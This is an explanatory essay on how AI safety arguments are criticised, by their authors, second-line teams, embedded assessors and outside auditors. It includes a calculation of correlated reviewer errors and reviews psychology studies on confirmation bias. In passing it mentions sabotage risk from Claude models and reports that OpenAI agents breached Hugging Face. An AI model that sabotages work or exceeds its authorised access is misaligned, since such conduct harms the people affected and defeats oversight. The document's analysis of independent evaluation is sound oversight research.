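# Self-critique and independent red teams in AI development

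## What counts as self-critique and what counts as an independent red team

The companies that build large AI models also write the arguments that those models are safe to use. Self-critique here means that an author deliberately looks for reasons why their own safety argument may be wrong. A red team is a group of people whose task is to find how a system, plan or argument fails, and it is independent if it is free from the author's influence.

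Suppose a team tests a new model and reports that it cannot help an amateur break into the computers that run a power grid. Someone then has to try to show that this claim is false, or at least that the team doesn't yet know it is true. Whoever wrote the claim, a colleague, or an outside contractor could do this, and each would overlook different mistakes.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how a developer might defend almost exactly this claim. (Developers would find it harder to make for their strongest models now: OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The way such an argument fits together is the same for other dangerous tasks.)

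### What a safety argument contains

A safety argument is a developer's written case, with evidence, that the risk from a model is acceptable. A "safety case" is a safety argument with an explicit logical structure, a format that AI researchers took over from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation. A "risk report" is a document in which a company argues the point for particular models. In one such report, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.)

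A rough version of the argument for the power-grid claim starts from the broad claim that the model adds no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the team lists ways harm could come about, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The amateur and the power grid are one entry on the list. As a testable substitute, the team uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system, and sets a threshold, such as the score a cybersecurity apprentice would reach. If the amateur with the model scores below the threshold, the team concludes that the model cannot give an amateur this kind of help, and therefore that the risk is acceptable.

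Every step back up depends on an assumption. The exercises have to resemble real break-ins, the threshold has to be in the right place, and the testers must have got everything out of the model that an attacker could. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions into the case as side-claims and add "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. One defeater is that a hostile state may have better training data than the testers had, and so may get more out of the same model. Another is that the testers may pick tasks the model does badly, because their employer wants to release it. Some side-claims remain unsupported assumptions even in the finished template, including the claim that the testers have thought of every important way a test can understate what a model can do.

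The power-grid argument rests on inability (the model cannot do the task). A developer can also argue from control (the model could do the task, but safeguards prevent it) or from trustworthiness (the model could do it, but reliably will not). None of these arguments guarantees anything by itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and warns that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems.

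### Attacking the model and attacking the argument

In the AI industry, "red-teaming" usually means an attack on a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* defines it as trying to make AI systems misbehave in order to expose flaws. A critic of the power-grid claim could do this by giving the model better tools and training it further until an amateur gets into a mock control room with its help, since one success would disprove the claim.

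The critic could also examine the argument instead of testing the model. Suppose the testers ran the exercises without letting the model execute code, which a real attacker would certainly allow. The model may still be harmless, but the low score is no longer a reason to think so. A critic can even accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. METR (2026) agreed with an Anthropic report on automated research that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

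The subject here is criticism of the safety argument. Attacks on models serve as evidence, and failed attacks need the most care. If a red team spends a week attacking the model and fails, the developer will cite that failure in the safety argument, and somebody has to ask how skilled the attackers were and what the developer let them use.

### The ladder of critics

The author knows the most about the work behind a claim. For example, the author may be the only person who remembers that the team dropped the hardest exercises because they took too long to run, but the author also has the most to lose by mentioning it.

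The next case is the devil's advocate, a colleague assigned to argue against a proposal whatever he or she believes. A colleague who really thinks that the model could help an amateur break into the power grid is offering authentic dissent, even if the two use the same words.

Larger companies add a second line, a group inside the same company that reviews the first line's check. The first line is the people who do the work and first check it, here the people who ran the tests and wrote the claim. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the head of Anthropic's stress-testing team uses these terms to describe the team's job, which is to look for holes in the company's own safety reports.

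An outside reviewer is a person or body that the developer does not employ. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. They reserve the word "audit" for assessments in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a company's claims and measure its practices against a standard.

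An embedded assessor is an outside reviewer who works inside the company, with continuing access to staff and internal systems. The arrangement dates from September 2026, when Anthropic announced one with the consulting firm Accenture. The assessors will observe models during training and speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic's description in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. For the power-grid claim, an embedded assessor could ask the engineer who ran the exercises what happened to the hard ones, whereas an ordinary outside reviewer would learn only the score.

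Brundage and colleagues point out that insiders have access but lack the credibility of someone without a conflict of interest, while outsiders often have that credibility but lack access. The ladder is therefore not a ranking from worst to best. Embedding is an attempt to get both access and credibility. Anyone on the ladder except the author can also serve on a red team. Authors who attack their own argument are doing self-critique, however hard they attack it.

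### The five parts of independence

People tend to speak of a reviewer as independent or not. It is more useful to ask five things about whoever is checking the power-grid claim:

- Reporting line: can the author, or the author's boss, give the reviewer orders?
- Pay: whose money does the reviewer live on?
- Appointment: who chose this reviewer, and who can choose another one next time?
- Access to evidence: what may the reviewer see, and for how long?
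- Right to publish: does the reviewer need permission to make the findings public?

A red team may be independent in some ways but not others. A consultancy might take a large fee from the developer under a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. A university researcher might take no money from the developer and answer to nobody there, but be limited to the public version of the model and unable to see the tests behind the developer's claim. Even that access may depend on the developer's goodwill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites work on researchers who risk losing access or facing legal threats because they probe models.

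Real arrangements are just as mixed. METR now has six people inside Anthropic with company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic chose METR and can require narrow redactions, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risk. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes its disclosure that its work with non-public models and its subsidised use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them.

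Anthropic has promised Accenture employee-like access too, but in October 2026 it said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, as CNA reports. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and Accenture has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, is separate from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave SecureBio four business days with its Astra model, though a standard adopted by several evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio currently needs approval to publish its work with Anthropic.

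OpenAI named four assessors of its own in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data and unfinished models, far more than most outsiders get. They are less independent in how they are appointed. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and also picks the employees the team may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

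Public statements about independence often focus on money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that set minimum conditions for "meaningfully independent" evaluators: AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment contingent on what they find. These conditions are sensible, but they don't guarantee that reviewers can see what they need to or disclose what they find.

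One way to combine the five parts above is to let the weakest one set the overall grade. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits this way, so that a high mark in one respect cannot make up for a low mark in another. It uses different axes: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The weakest-link rule seems right for access and publication, at least if the aim is to inform the public, because outsiders learn little unless the reviewer can both examine the system and publish the findings. The rule is less obvious for pay, since a fee does not by itself stop a reviewer from seeing problems, and experiments have to settle how much it biases the reviewer's judgement.

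### Correlated errors

A reviewer can do well on all five parts and still miss the same flaws as the author. Both may have trained in the same field, for example, and assume that capture-the-flag exercises are a good stand-in for real break-ins. Shared background is hard to avoid in such a small profession. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had careers that crossed. When two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, their errors are correlated, and the second reviewer finds fewer new flaws than his or her skill would suggest.

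The loss is easy to calculate. Take two reviewers who each miss 30% of the flaws in arguments like the one about the power grid. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the flaws. In general

P(both miss) = p_A·p_B + ρ·√[p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B)]

where p_A and p_B are the shares of flaws that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses: 0 if the misses are unrelated, and 1, for two equally good reviewers, if they miss exactly the same flaws. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this relation to AI auditors, but it holds for any two reviewers. When both miss the same share p, it reduces to p² + ρp(1 − p). At a correlation of 0.5 that gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, so 19.5% of the flaws now get past both.

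Someone who hires a second reviewer wants them to catch the flaws that the first reviewer missed. An independent second reviewer catches 70% of those flaws. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only 35% of them, despite still catching 70% of all flaws.

| Share the second reviewer misses alone | Correlation with the first reviewer, who misses 30% | Share both miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
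| 30% | 0 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 50% | 0 | 15% |
| 65% | 0 | 19.5% |

The last two rows are relevant to choosing a second reviewer. One who misses half of all flaws, independently of the first reviewer, leaves fewer undetected than a much better one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. The independent reviewer keeps this advantage unless they miss 65% of flaws or more. So if a good cybersecurity tester has already checked the power-grid claim, the developer may gain more from a middling reviewer with a different background, such as an engineer who runs power grids, than from another good tester. This assumes that the engineer's errors are unrelated to the tester's, and it doesn't account for false alarms.

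What the second reviewer does also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, says outside assessment can confirm a developer's claims, bring in independent methods and supplement expertise. A reviewer who only reruns the developer's exercises can confirm the reported score, but not that the exercises were hard enough.

Hiring more reviewers of the same sort doesn't help much either. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that reviewers with the same blind spot all miss the same fixed share of flaws, and that their misses among the remaining flaws are independent. With the figures above, that fixed share is about 17.6%. Two reviewers together miss 19.5%, three miss 17.9%, and a hundred would still miss 17.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many independent reviewers it would take for the average of their misses to vary as little as that of a panel of n. The number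 is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which at a correlation of 0.5 stays below two however large the panel is.

The correlation between what two reviewers miss probably can't be reduced to zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by the software researchers Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. A later theoretical explanation was that some inputs are hard for everybody, and some flaws in safety arguments are presumably hard for everybody to find. A company also can't estimate the correlation from its ordinary reviews, because a flaw that both reviewers miss leaves no record. Someone would have to plant known flaws in an argument and see which ones each reviewer finds, or wait for the missed flaws to show up in use.

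## Four views of what makes a team find its own mistakes

Suppose someone planted ten flaws in the power-grid argument and its authors found only two. Some people would have the company train the authors to look harder. Others would bring in a critic who disagrees with them, and a third group would ask who pays the people doing the checking. Sceptics think the whole exercise mostly makes everyone feel better about the argument.

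These views were mostly developed with scientists, engineers or accountants in mind, so applying them to AI companies takes some guesswork.

### Habit: people can learn to look for their own errors

In *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement speech at Caltech, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) asked scientists for more honesty than just not lying. They should report everything that might make an experiment invalid, including other explanations for the result and how they ruled those out. He contrasted this with an advertisement claiming that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but it is true of any oil at the right temperature. A team does something similar if it reports a low score on the power-grid exercises without mentioning that it barred the model from running code.

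The case for habit goes roughly like this:

1. Authors easily fool themselves about their own work, but they also know better than anyone where it might be wrong.
2. They can guard against fooling themselves by doing particular things, such as writing down rival explanations and committing to publish whichever way the result comes out.
3. People can learn to do these things, and can then do them on new subjects.
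4. So a team that wants to find its own mistakes should teach its members to look for them.

Feynman expects other experimenters to repeat the work, so its author is not the only one checking it. This is his answer to the objection that people who easily fool themselves are a poor choice for checking their own work. An author who discloses doubts helps the others judge it. For example, if the author who made the power-grid claim mentions that the team dropped the hardest exercises, that is useful to a reviewer even if the author still believes the claim.

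People can also copy the form of science without doing what makes it work. Feynman took his title from his account of South Sea islanders who, after the war, built runways and a wooden hut for a controller in the hope that cargo planes would return. He thought that much educational and psychological research did the same. To show what was missing, he described a psychologist named Young, who in 1937 tried to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever he released them. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had been. Young painted the doors alike, changed the smell and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they recognised the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand. He arrived at the sand, which no standard checklist would have included, because he kept looking for reasons why his experiment didn't work.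 Feynman complained that later researchers went on running rats in the old way, so one good example evidently wasn't enough to spread the habit.

Some people who value the habit of looking for one's own mistakes have doubts about teaching it. Feynman knew of no course that covered it, and said that universities just hoped students would pick it up "by osmosis". In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security people think about how to make them fail. He suspects that this way of thinking is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. Still, he thinks anyone can practise it, and he admires a University of Washington course in which students look for weaknesses in everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after asking only for her last name. *Security is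 Mathematics* (2008), a programmer's more optimistic reply to Schneier, argues that four years in a mathematics department would teach it, because working out how to prove that a program is correct forces people to think about every edge case.

But the students in Schneier's examples mostly attack other people's systems, and someone who is good at that may still be lenient with their own safety argument. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran large forecasting tournaments, which are a closer parallel because forecasters have to correct their own judgements. However, forecasters find out whether they were right, often within months, while someone who writes a safety argument may never find out.

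### Division of labour: criticism has to come from someone else

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* that asking people to find the holes in their own arguments goes against what reasoning is for. They use "reasoning" to mean making or judging arguments, with the reasons at least partly spelled out, not thinking in general.

Their explanation starts from communication. Listeners learn a great deal from other people but risk being misled, so they check whether a speaker is trustworthy and whether the message fits what they already believe. If they won't take the speaker's word for something, the speaker has to give reasons, showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent with things they already accept. So people needed to be good at persuading others and at spotting bad arguments, and neither skill requires them to attack their own position.

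1. Reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and for judging their attempts to persuade us.
2. People who are making an argument therefore look mostly for support for their own side.
3. People who are judging someone else's argument, and have no stake in the answer, are much more even-handed.
4. So a group finds more errors if its members disagree, want the right answer, and leave it to one another to find the holes.

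Mercier and Sperber use "confirmation bias" for what many psychologists call myside bias, the tendency to look for support for one's own side. They think this tendency does harm mainly when people reason alone or among people who agree with them. In a real debate it saves work, because each person develops the case for one answer and nobody has to examine every answer thoroughly.

The evolutionary story is the most speculative part. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have begun as argument, but thinks that people later used it for reflection and important decisions. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran suggest that private reasoning is a conversation turned inward, and that its purpose is to reach new conclusions. Mercier and Sperber reply that reasoning can serve private thought, but that if this were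 its main purpose, it would not need to resemble a debate. Programmers, for example, don't usually build two sides into reasoning software. The dispute makes little practical difference, because Evans agrees that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that is already a reason to get a second opinion.

The psychologist Christopher Wolfe objects that arguments persuade readers better when they raise and rebut the other side, so helping people persuade can't be the reason myside bias exists. Mercier and Sperber answer that writing essays is a specialised skill, like writing novels. In conversation, a speaker can offer the first passable argument and wait to see whether anybody objects.

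Deanna Kuhn, who studies how young people learn to argue, objects that Mercier and Sperber describe what people usually do and neglect what they could do after months of practice in debate. Mercier and Sperber concede that people can gain some control over their own bias, but think this takes great effort and is uncommon even among scientists. So they disagree with Feynman only in part, about how many people can acquire the habit and whether it is worth the effort when it's easier to let someone else find the flaws.

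It is also unclear how well people judge other people's arguments. The philosopher Maralee Harrell says that without training, people often can't identify an argument's premises or explain how they support the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber compare this to a fluent speaker not knowing what a verb is. This is a reasonable defence of their theory, but it makes the theory less useful for safety arguments. Reviewing a safety case means following a long technical document with dozens of linked claims. That is much closer to the academic skill Harrell describes than to everyday argument, so even a critic who disagrees with the author may need training.

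Critics point out that many groups have talked themselves into disasters. Mercier and Sperber reply that this happens when the members agree from the start, so each gives the others more reasons for the shared opinion and nobody challenges those reasons. They accept that groups can also decide badly because people try to save face or pursue their own ends. Even a genuine debate can reach the wrong conclusion if the participants lack knowledge. Their example is the early twentieth-century geologists who rejected continental drift but, in their view, reasoned competently from what was known at the time. Cybersecurity testers with a shared blind spot could likewise reason competently and still misjudge the power-grid claim.

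The philosopher Helen Longino reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that scientists interpret evidence in light of background assumptions, which are hard to notice when all their colleagues share them. She therefore held that a community achieves objectivity through criticism. The community has to provide places for criticism, share some standards, keep status from settling disputes, and respond to critics, so a company that hired excellent critics and then ignored them would not meet her conditions.

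Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. If so, companies may bring in critics less often than they should.

### Incentives: critics find what their position rewards

Feynman ended his speech by wishing the students a job in which they wouldn't have to give up their integrity to keep their position or their funding. He evidently thought that the wrong job could break a good habit. Mercier and Sperber expect fair judgement only from people with no stake in the outcome. Researchers who study auditors focus on these worries, and add that people under pressure may not feel it.

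An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of shareholders and others who rely on them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that the real problem in auditing is unconscious bias, not fraud, and that even an honest and meticulous auditor can distort the figures without meaning to.

1. Accounts leave room for judgement.
2. Where there is room for judgement, people who want a particular conclusion drift towards it without noticing.
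3. Companies hire, pay and can fire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to want a favourable conclusion.
4. So honest auditors will go on favouring their clients until somebody removes the conflict of interest.

Bazerman and colleagues think stricter rules can only partly limit auditors' discretion, because bookkeeping is often subjective. Their point applies even more strongly to safety arguments. There's no settled rule about how closely an exercise must resemble a real break-in, or whether an apprentice's score is the right threshold, and a reviewer who wants to approve the power-grid claim can find a respectable reason to be generous on both.

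Auditors have professional training and a code of ethics, and they face penalties if they break it, but Bazerman and Loewenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions". Penalties deter people who know they are biasing a judgement, and these auditors don't know it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for this process, in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Tetlock also ran the forecasting tournaments, so one can believe both that people can learn to judge better and that a conflict of interest can spoil their judgement. Bazerman's team also tested the idea on working auditors.

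Auditors might instead protect their reputation, since a signature is of little use if nobody trusts it. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) answer with the history of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Its founder once refused a request by saying he wouldn't do it for all the money in Chicago. Decades later, the firm's professional standards group was losing influence to the salesmen, and new employees heard that Andersen was its clients' business partner. The firm collapsed in 2002, after the Enron scandal. One firm's history can't show that the bias was unconscious, and some people at Andersen may have known what they were doing. But the case is a useful warning that a second-line review group can keep its standards and still become useless if the people who make decisions stop listening to it.

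Bazerman doesn't think having auditors check one another solves the problem either. According to the trade-press report *Harvard Professor* (2002), he and his colleagues expected such checks to reduce outright fraud, but not the unconscious bias of auditors who depend on their clients for other work. Accenture's double role as Anthropic's assessor and business partner is the kind of arrangement that would worry them.

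Bazerman and Loewenstein propose eliminating the conflict of interest altogether, which is harder in AI than in accounting. A law could have someone other than the developer choose and pay the reviewer. But as long as the developer controls access to unreleased models, the reviewer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as METR has acknowledged in its own case. So for AI companies, it probably makes more sense to ask how much conflict remains than whether there is any.

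### Scepticism: much red teaming reassures more than it corrects

Michael Feffer and colleagues raised the sceptical question of whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater" in the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They found that people used "red teaming" for activities with very different purposes, methods and ways of reporting. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, but thought that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre.

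A sceptic could build on this as follows:

1. So many different exercises count as red teaming that the bare fact that one took place tells an outsider very little.
2. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked the time, skill or access to find anything, but the company can still cite the result in its favour.
3. The company usually decides what the red team examines, what it may publish and what happens to its findings.
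4. So much red teaming will raise confidence in a safety argument by more than it improves the argument.

A defender can reply that exercises differ because the risks differ, and that a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons shouldn't look like a test for hacking. Evaluators have also begun to agree on minimum conditions, including how much time an evaluation needs. The sceptic will point out that SecureBio got only a fraction of that time with OpenAI's Astra.

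The defender can also say that a failed attack is still some evidence, which is true, and a small calculation shows how much. Let π be the probability, before the exercise, that the argument has a serious flaw, and d the probability that the red team would find such a flaw if it existed. If the team raises no false alarms, then

P(flaw | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Suppose π is 50%. If a team that would find the flaw 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. In either case, the company can announce that its red team found no serious flaws. The sceptic complains that readers will respond as if the team were the good one, even though they can't tell which it was.

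Feynman said that a scientist who advises a government isn't giving scientific advice, and is "being used", if officials publish the advice only when they like it. The same would apply to a red team whose report the company publishes only when it is favourable. A defender of red teaming could reply that companies can fix flaws without telling anyone, so the public record makes red teaming look less useful than it is. The sceptic can accept this and still say that outsiders shouldn't feel reassured by corrections they can't see.

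Developments since 2024 give the defender a better reply. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and a reviewer who can do this is harder to use just for show. But publishing a criticism doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, and a determined sceptic will want an example of a release that a company delayed or changed because of what a critic found.

### Where the predictions differ

The views overlap a good deal, so a case in which a well-trained, unpaid outsider finds a flaw and the company fixes it would do little to distinguish them. Mixed cases are more informative. Suppose an outside reviewer sincerely doubts the power-grid claim but gets most of their income from the developer. Mercier and Sperber would expect the doubt to produce good objections. Bazerman and colleagues would expect the reviewer to become less doubtful over time and to believe that the evidence caused the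 change.

People who hold these views made some of the predictions below themselves. Mercier and Sperber, for instance, wrote that paying people to find the right answer may make them reason more but leaves them just as biased. Many of the other predictions, especially those about outsiders, are inferences from the views' premises.

| Disputed point | Habit | Division of labour | Incentives | Scepticism |
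| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do experts criticise their own proposals unprompted? | Yes, if they have learned to; otherwise seldom | Seldom, and mostly to prepare for objections | When finding a flaw costs them little | They admit small flaws and keep the conclusion |
| Does training carry over to new subjects? | Yes, with practice | For a few people, after a lot of effort | Perhaps, but it won't remove bias while the conflict of interest remains | People pick up the vocabulary more readily than the skill |
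| Assigned or sincere critics? | A trained critic does well in either role | Sincere critics do better; assigned ones settle for a passable objection | It depends on what each stands to lose by objecting | Assigned critics mainly let the company say that somebody objected |
| Insiders or outsiders? | Trained insiders, who know where the work is weak | Whoever really disagrees | Outsiders who don't depend on the company | Outsiders add little unless they choose what to examine and may publish |
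| What does pay do? | Little to people with a firm habit, unless their job is at risk | Paying for right answers buys more reasoning, with the same bias | It shifts judgement towards the payer, unnoticed | It lets the payer narrow what the critic examines |
| Does criticism change decisions? | Yes, often before anyone else sees the proposal | Yes, if people disagree and want the right answer; otherwise they choose what is easiest to justify | When the people deciding don't gain by ignoring it | Seldom; the release usually goes ahead as planned |

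## Whether experts look for flaws in their own proposals

Psychologists have mostly studied this question with puzzles, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can see which mistakes people look for. The participants were usually students or paid volunteers, so the results show how people test ideas without special knowledge. Studies of chess players and working scientists give some idea of what expertise changes.

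### Guessing a rule

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) individually told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, which they had to discover by writing down other sets of three numbers and their reason for choosing each set. After each set, the experimenter told them whether it fitted the rule. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

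The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up in twos, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both the guess and the real rule. Every such set gets a "yes", however many a student tries. A set such as 1, 17, 23 breaks the guess but also gets a "yes", so that one test shows the guess is too narrow.

Only six students got the rule right the first time. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The six successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the 22 whose first announcement was wrong tried fewer than four. Fifteen of those 22 hadn't tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down, and 18 of the 22 announced a rule that was, or included, their first idea.

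One 19-year-old tried three sets of numbers that all rose by two, then said the rule was adding two, since the numbers "can hardly have any other connection". When she learned this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her next attempt restated that rule in different words, and after 45 minutes she gave up. Two other students also reworded a rule and thought it was new. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people conclude that a failed spell was mispronounced.

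Wason considered whether the students had announced rules just to leave, but they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. He also acknowledged that they might have expected one obvious answer, as in the number-series problems they already knew. Ten of the 13 who announced only one wrong rule got it right on their next attempt. Most of them could therefore search for the rule properly once they were told they were wrong, though Wason noted that real life has no authority to tell people this.

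### When testing expected successes finds errors

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) explains the students' choices without assuming that they were seeking confirmation and avoiding being proved wrong. The students mostly tried cases that they expected to fit their guess, which Klayman and Ha call positive tests. In a negative test, a person tries a case that they expect not to fit. Either kind can prove a guess wrong if the result is a surprise. Positive tests were useless in the number puzzle only because the real rule was broader than the obvious guesses.

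Suppose a team has a theory about which of 1,000 hacking tasks a model can do. The theory picks out 100 tasks. The model can in fact do 100, but only 70 of them are on the team's list. The theory therefore contains 60 errors, 30 of each kind:

| What the team tests | Number of tasks | Errors among them | Chance that one test reveals an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks it thinks the model can do (positive tests) | 100 | 30 | 30% |
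| Tasks it thinks the model can't do (negative tests) | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |

A positive test is nine times as likely to reveal an error. More generally, if a theory picks out about as many cases as there really are, then

chance of an error per positive test / chance of an error per negative test = (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of all cases that really have the property, here 0.1. Positive tests are the better choice whenever p is below one half. Klayman and Ha think that most hypotheses outside the laboratory are of this kind, such as those about which people develop schizophrenia or which stars have planets.

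Now suppose the team's theory lists only the 70 tasks that it got right. The team could run all 70 positive tests, and every one would succeed without revealing the 30 tasks it had missed. The students were in the same position. Only negative tests can reveal the error, and each has a 30 in 930 chance of doing so, or about 3.2%. If the team instead listed 130 tasks, including all 100 that the model can do, only positive tests could reveal an error. A team can't usually tell in advance which of these situations it is in.

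One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. Klayman and Ha contrast a personnel director, who mainly wants to avoid hiring someone incompetent, with a doctor facing a serious infectious disease, who mainly wants to avoid missing a case. A team writing a safety argument is more like the doctor, because the dangerous mistake is to think the model can't do a task that it can. Positive tests never reveal that mistake, even in the first version of the example, where they reveal many harmless ones.

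The team could work through the other 900 tasks, finding an error about once in every 30 tries. A quicker way, which Klayman and Ha also analyse, is to start from cases known to have the property. Here, those are tasks that attackers or other testers have already got the model to do, and the team can check whether its theory predicted them. In the first version, the theory missed 30 of the 100 tasks the model can do, so each known success has a 30% chance of exposing a dangerous error, provided the known successes are a fair sample. A team may therefore learn more by checking its theory against real incidents than by running more tests it expects the model to fail.

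Even so, people may not choose their tests wisely. Klayman and Ha suspect that people use positive tests by default, and don't notice when the default stops working because it usually works. They also describe a version of the number puzzle by Ryan Tweney and colleagues. Instead of calling each set right or wrong, the experimenter called it DAX if the numbers were increasing and MED if they weren't. People did much better, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a second rule to discover and ran positive tests on that as well. The people who made the power-grid claim could try something similar by writing out the opposite theory, that the model can help an amateur, and listing what they would expect to see if it were true. It is unknown whether a method that works on number puzzles would work there.

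People may also test a hypothesis differently when they came up with it themselves. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but used a different strategy when they had to generate it too.

### Judging one's own argument in disguise

People who accept their own bad arguments might simply be poor judges of arguments. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) by having people review their own arguments without realising the arguments were theirs.

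Researchers recruited 237 people in the United States online and gave them five short logic problems. The participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reason. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answers. On the fourth problem, the researchers falsely told each participant that he or she had given a different answer, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as someone else's.

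When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% said they had noticed it. Of those who had not noticed, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than their arguments for right ones (41%), and the share of correct answers in this group rose from 41% to 62%.

A second experiment, with 174 people, examined what happens while people write an argument. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance, so writing the justification did little to correct mistakes. (The paper's discussion gives 5% for wrong answers, which doesn't match its results.) The researchers then repeated the trick. Of those who didn't notice, 58% rejected their own argument. The rate was 69% among those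 who had argued for a wrong answer and 43% among those who had argued for a right one.

This result supports Mercier and Sperber less clearly than it seems to, because the trick made participants believe both that somebody else had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues, who include Mercier, attribute the effect to the disagreement. In their view, people go easy on any argument whose conclusion they accept, whoever wrote it. If they are right, a colleague who already thinks the model is harmless will read the power-grid argument about as leniently as its author did. An experiment could separate the two explanations by presenting people's own arguments as somebody else's while telling them truthfully which answer they had given.

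Participants who mistook their own arguments for someone else's also rejected more than 40% of the good ones, so a company that hands its safety argument to a critic should expect some bad objections along with useful ones. These figures are hard to apply to experts. Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the trick, so the figures come disproportionately from people who were struggling. The participants were also paid 70 cents for about ten minutes of work. An expert who has spent months on a safety argument knows far more about where it might fail, but may also have become attached to it.

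### Chess masters and their opponents

When a chess player thinks a move is good, that judgment is a hypothesis that the opponent's best reply can refute. In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) asked whether strong players look for that reply before they move.

Cowley and Byrne tested 20 members of the Irish Chess Union, and their paper compares five masters, including a grandmaster, with five experienced but much weaker players. Each player thought aloud while choosing a move in six positions, three normal and three random, with three minutes for each. The comparison covers only the normal positions. Afterwards the players rated every line of play they had considered as good, bad or neutral for themselves. The chess program Fritz 8 then evaluated the lines the players had spelled out completely. Cowley and Byrne counted a falsification whenever a player judged a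 line to be bad and Fritz also rated it bad. The masters averaged 3.2 falsifications and the weaker players 1.2.

The evidence for this difference is weaker than the reported p-value of .039 suggests. That value fits only a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that masters will do better. The usual two-tailed test gives about .08. With five people in each group, one unusual player could also change the result.

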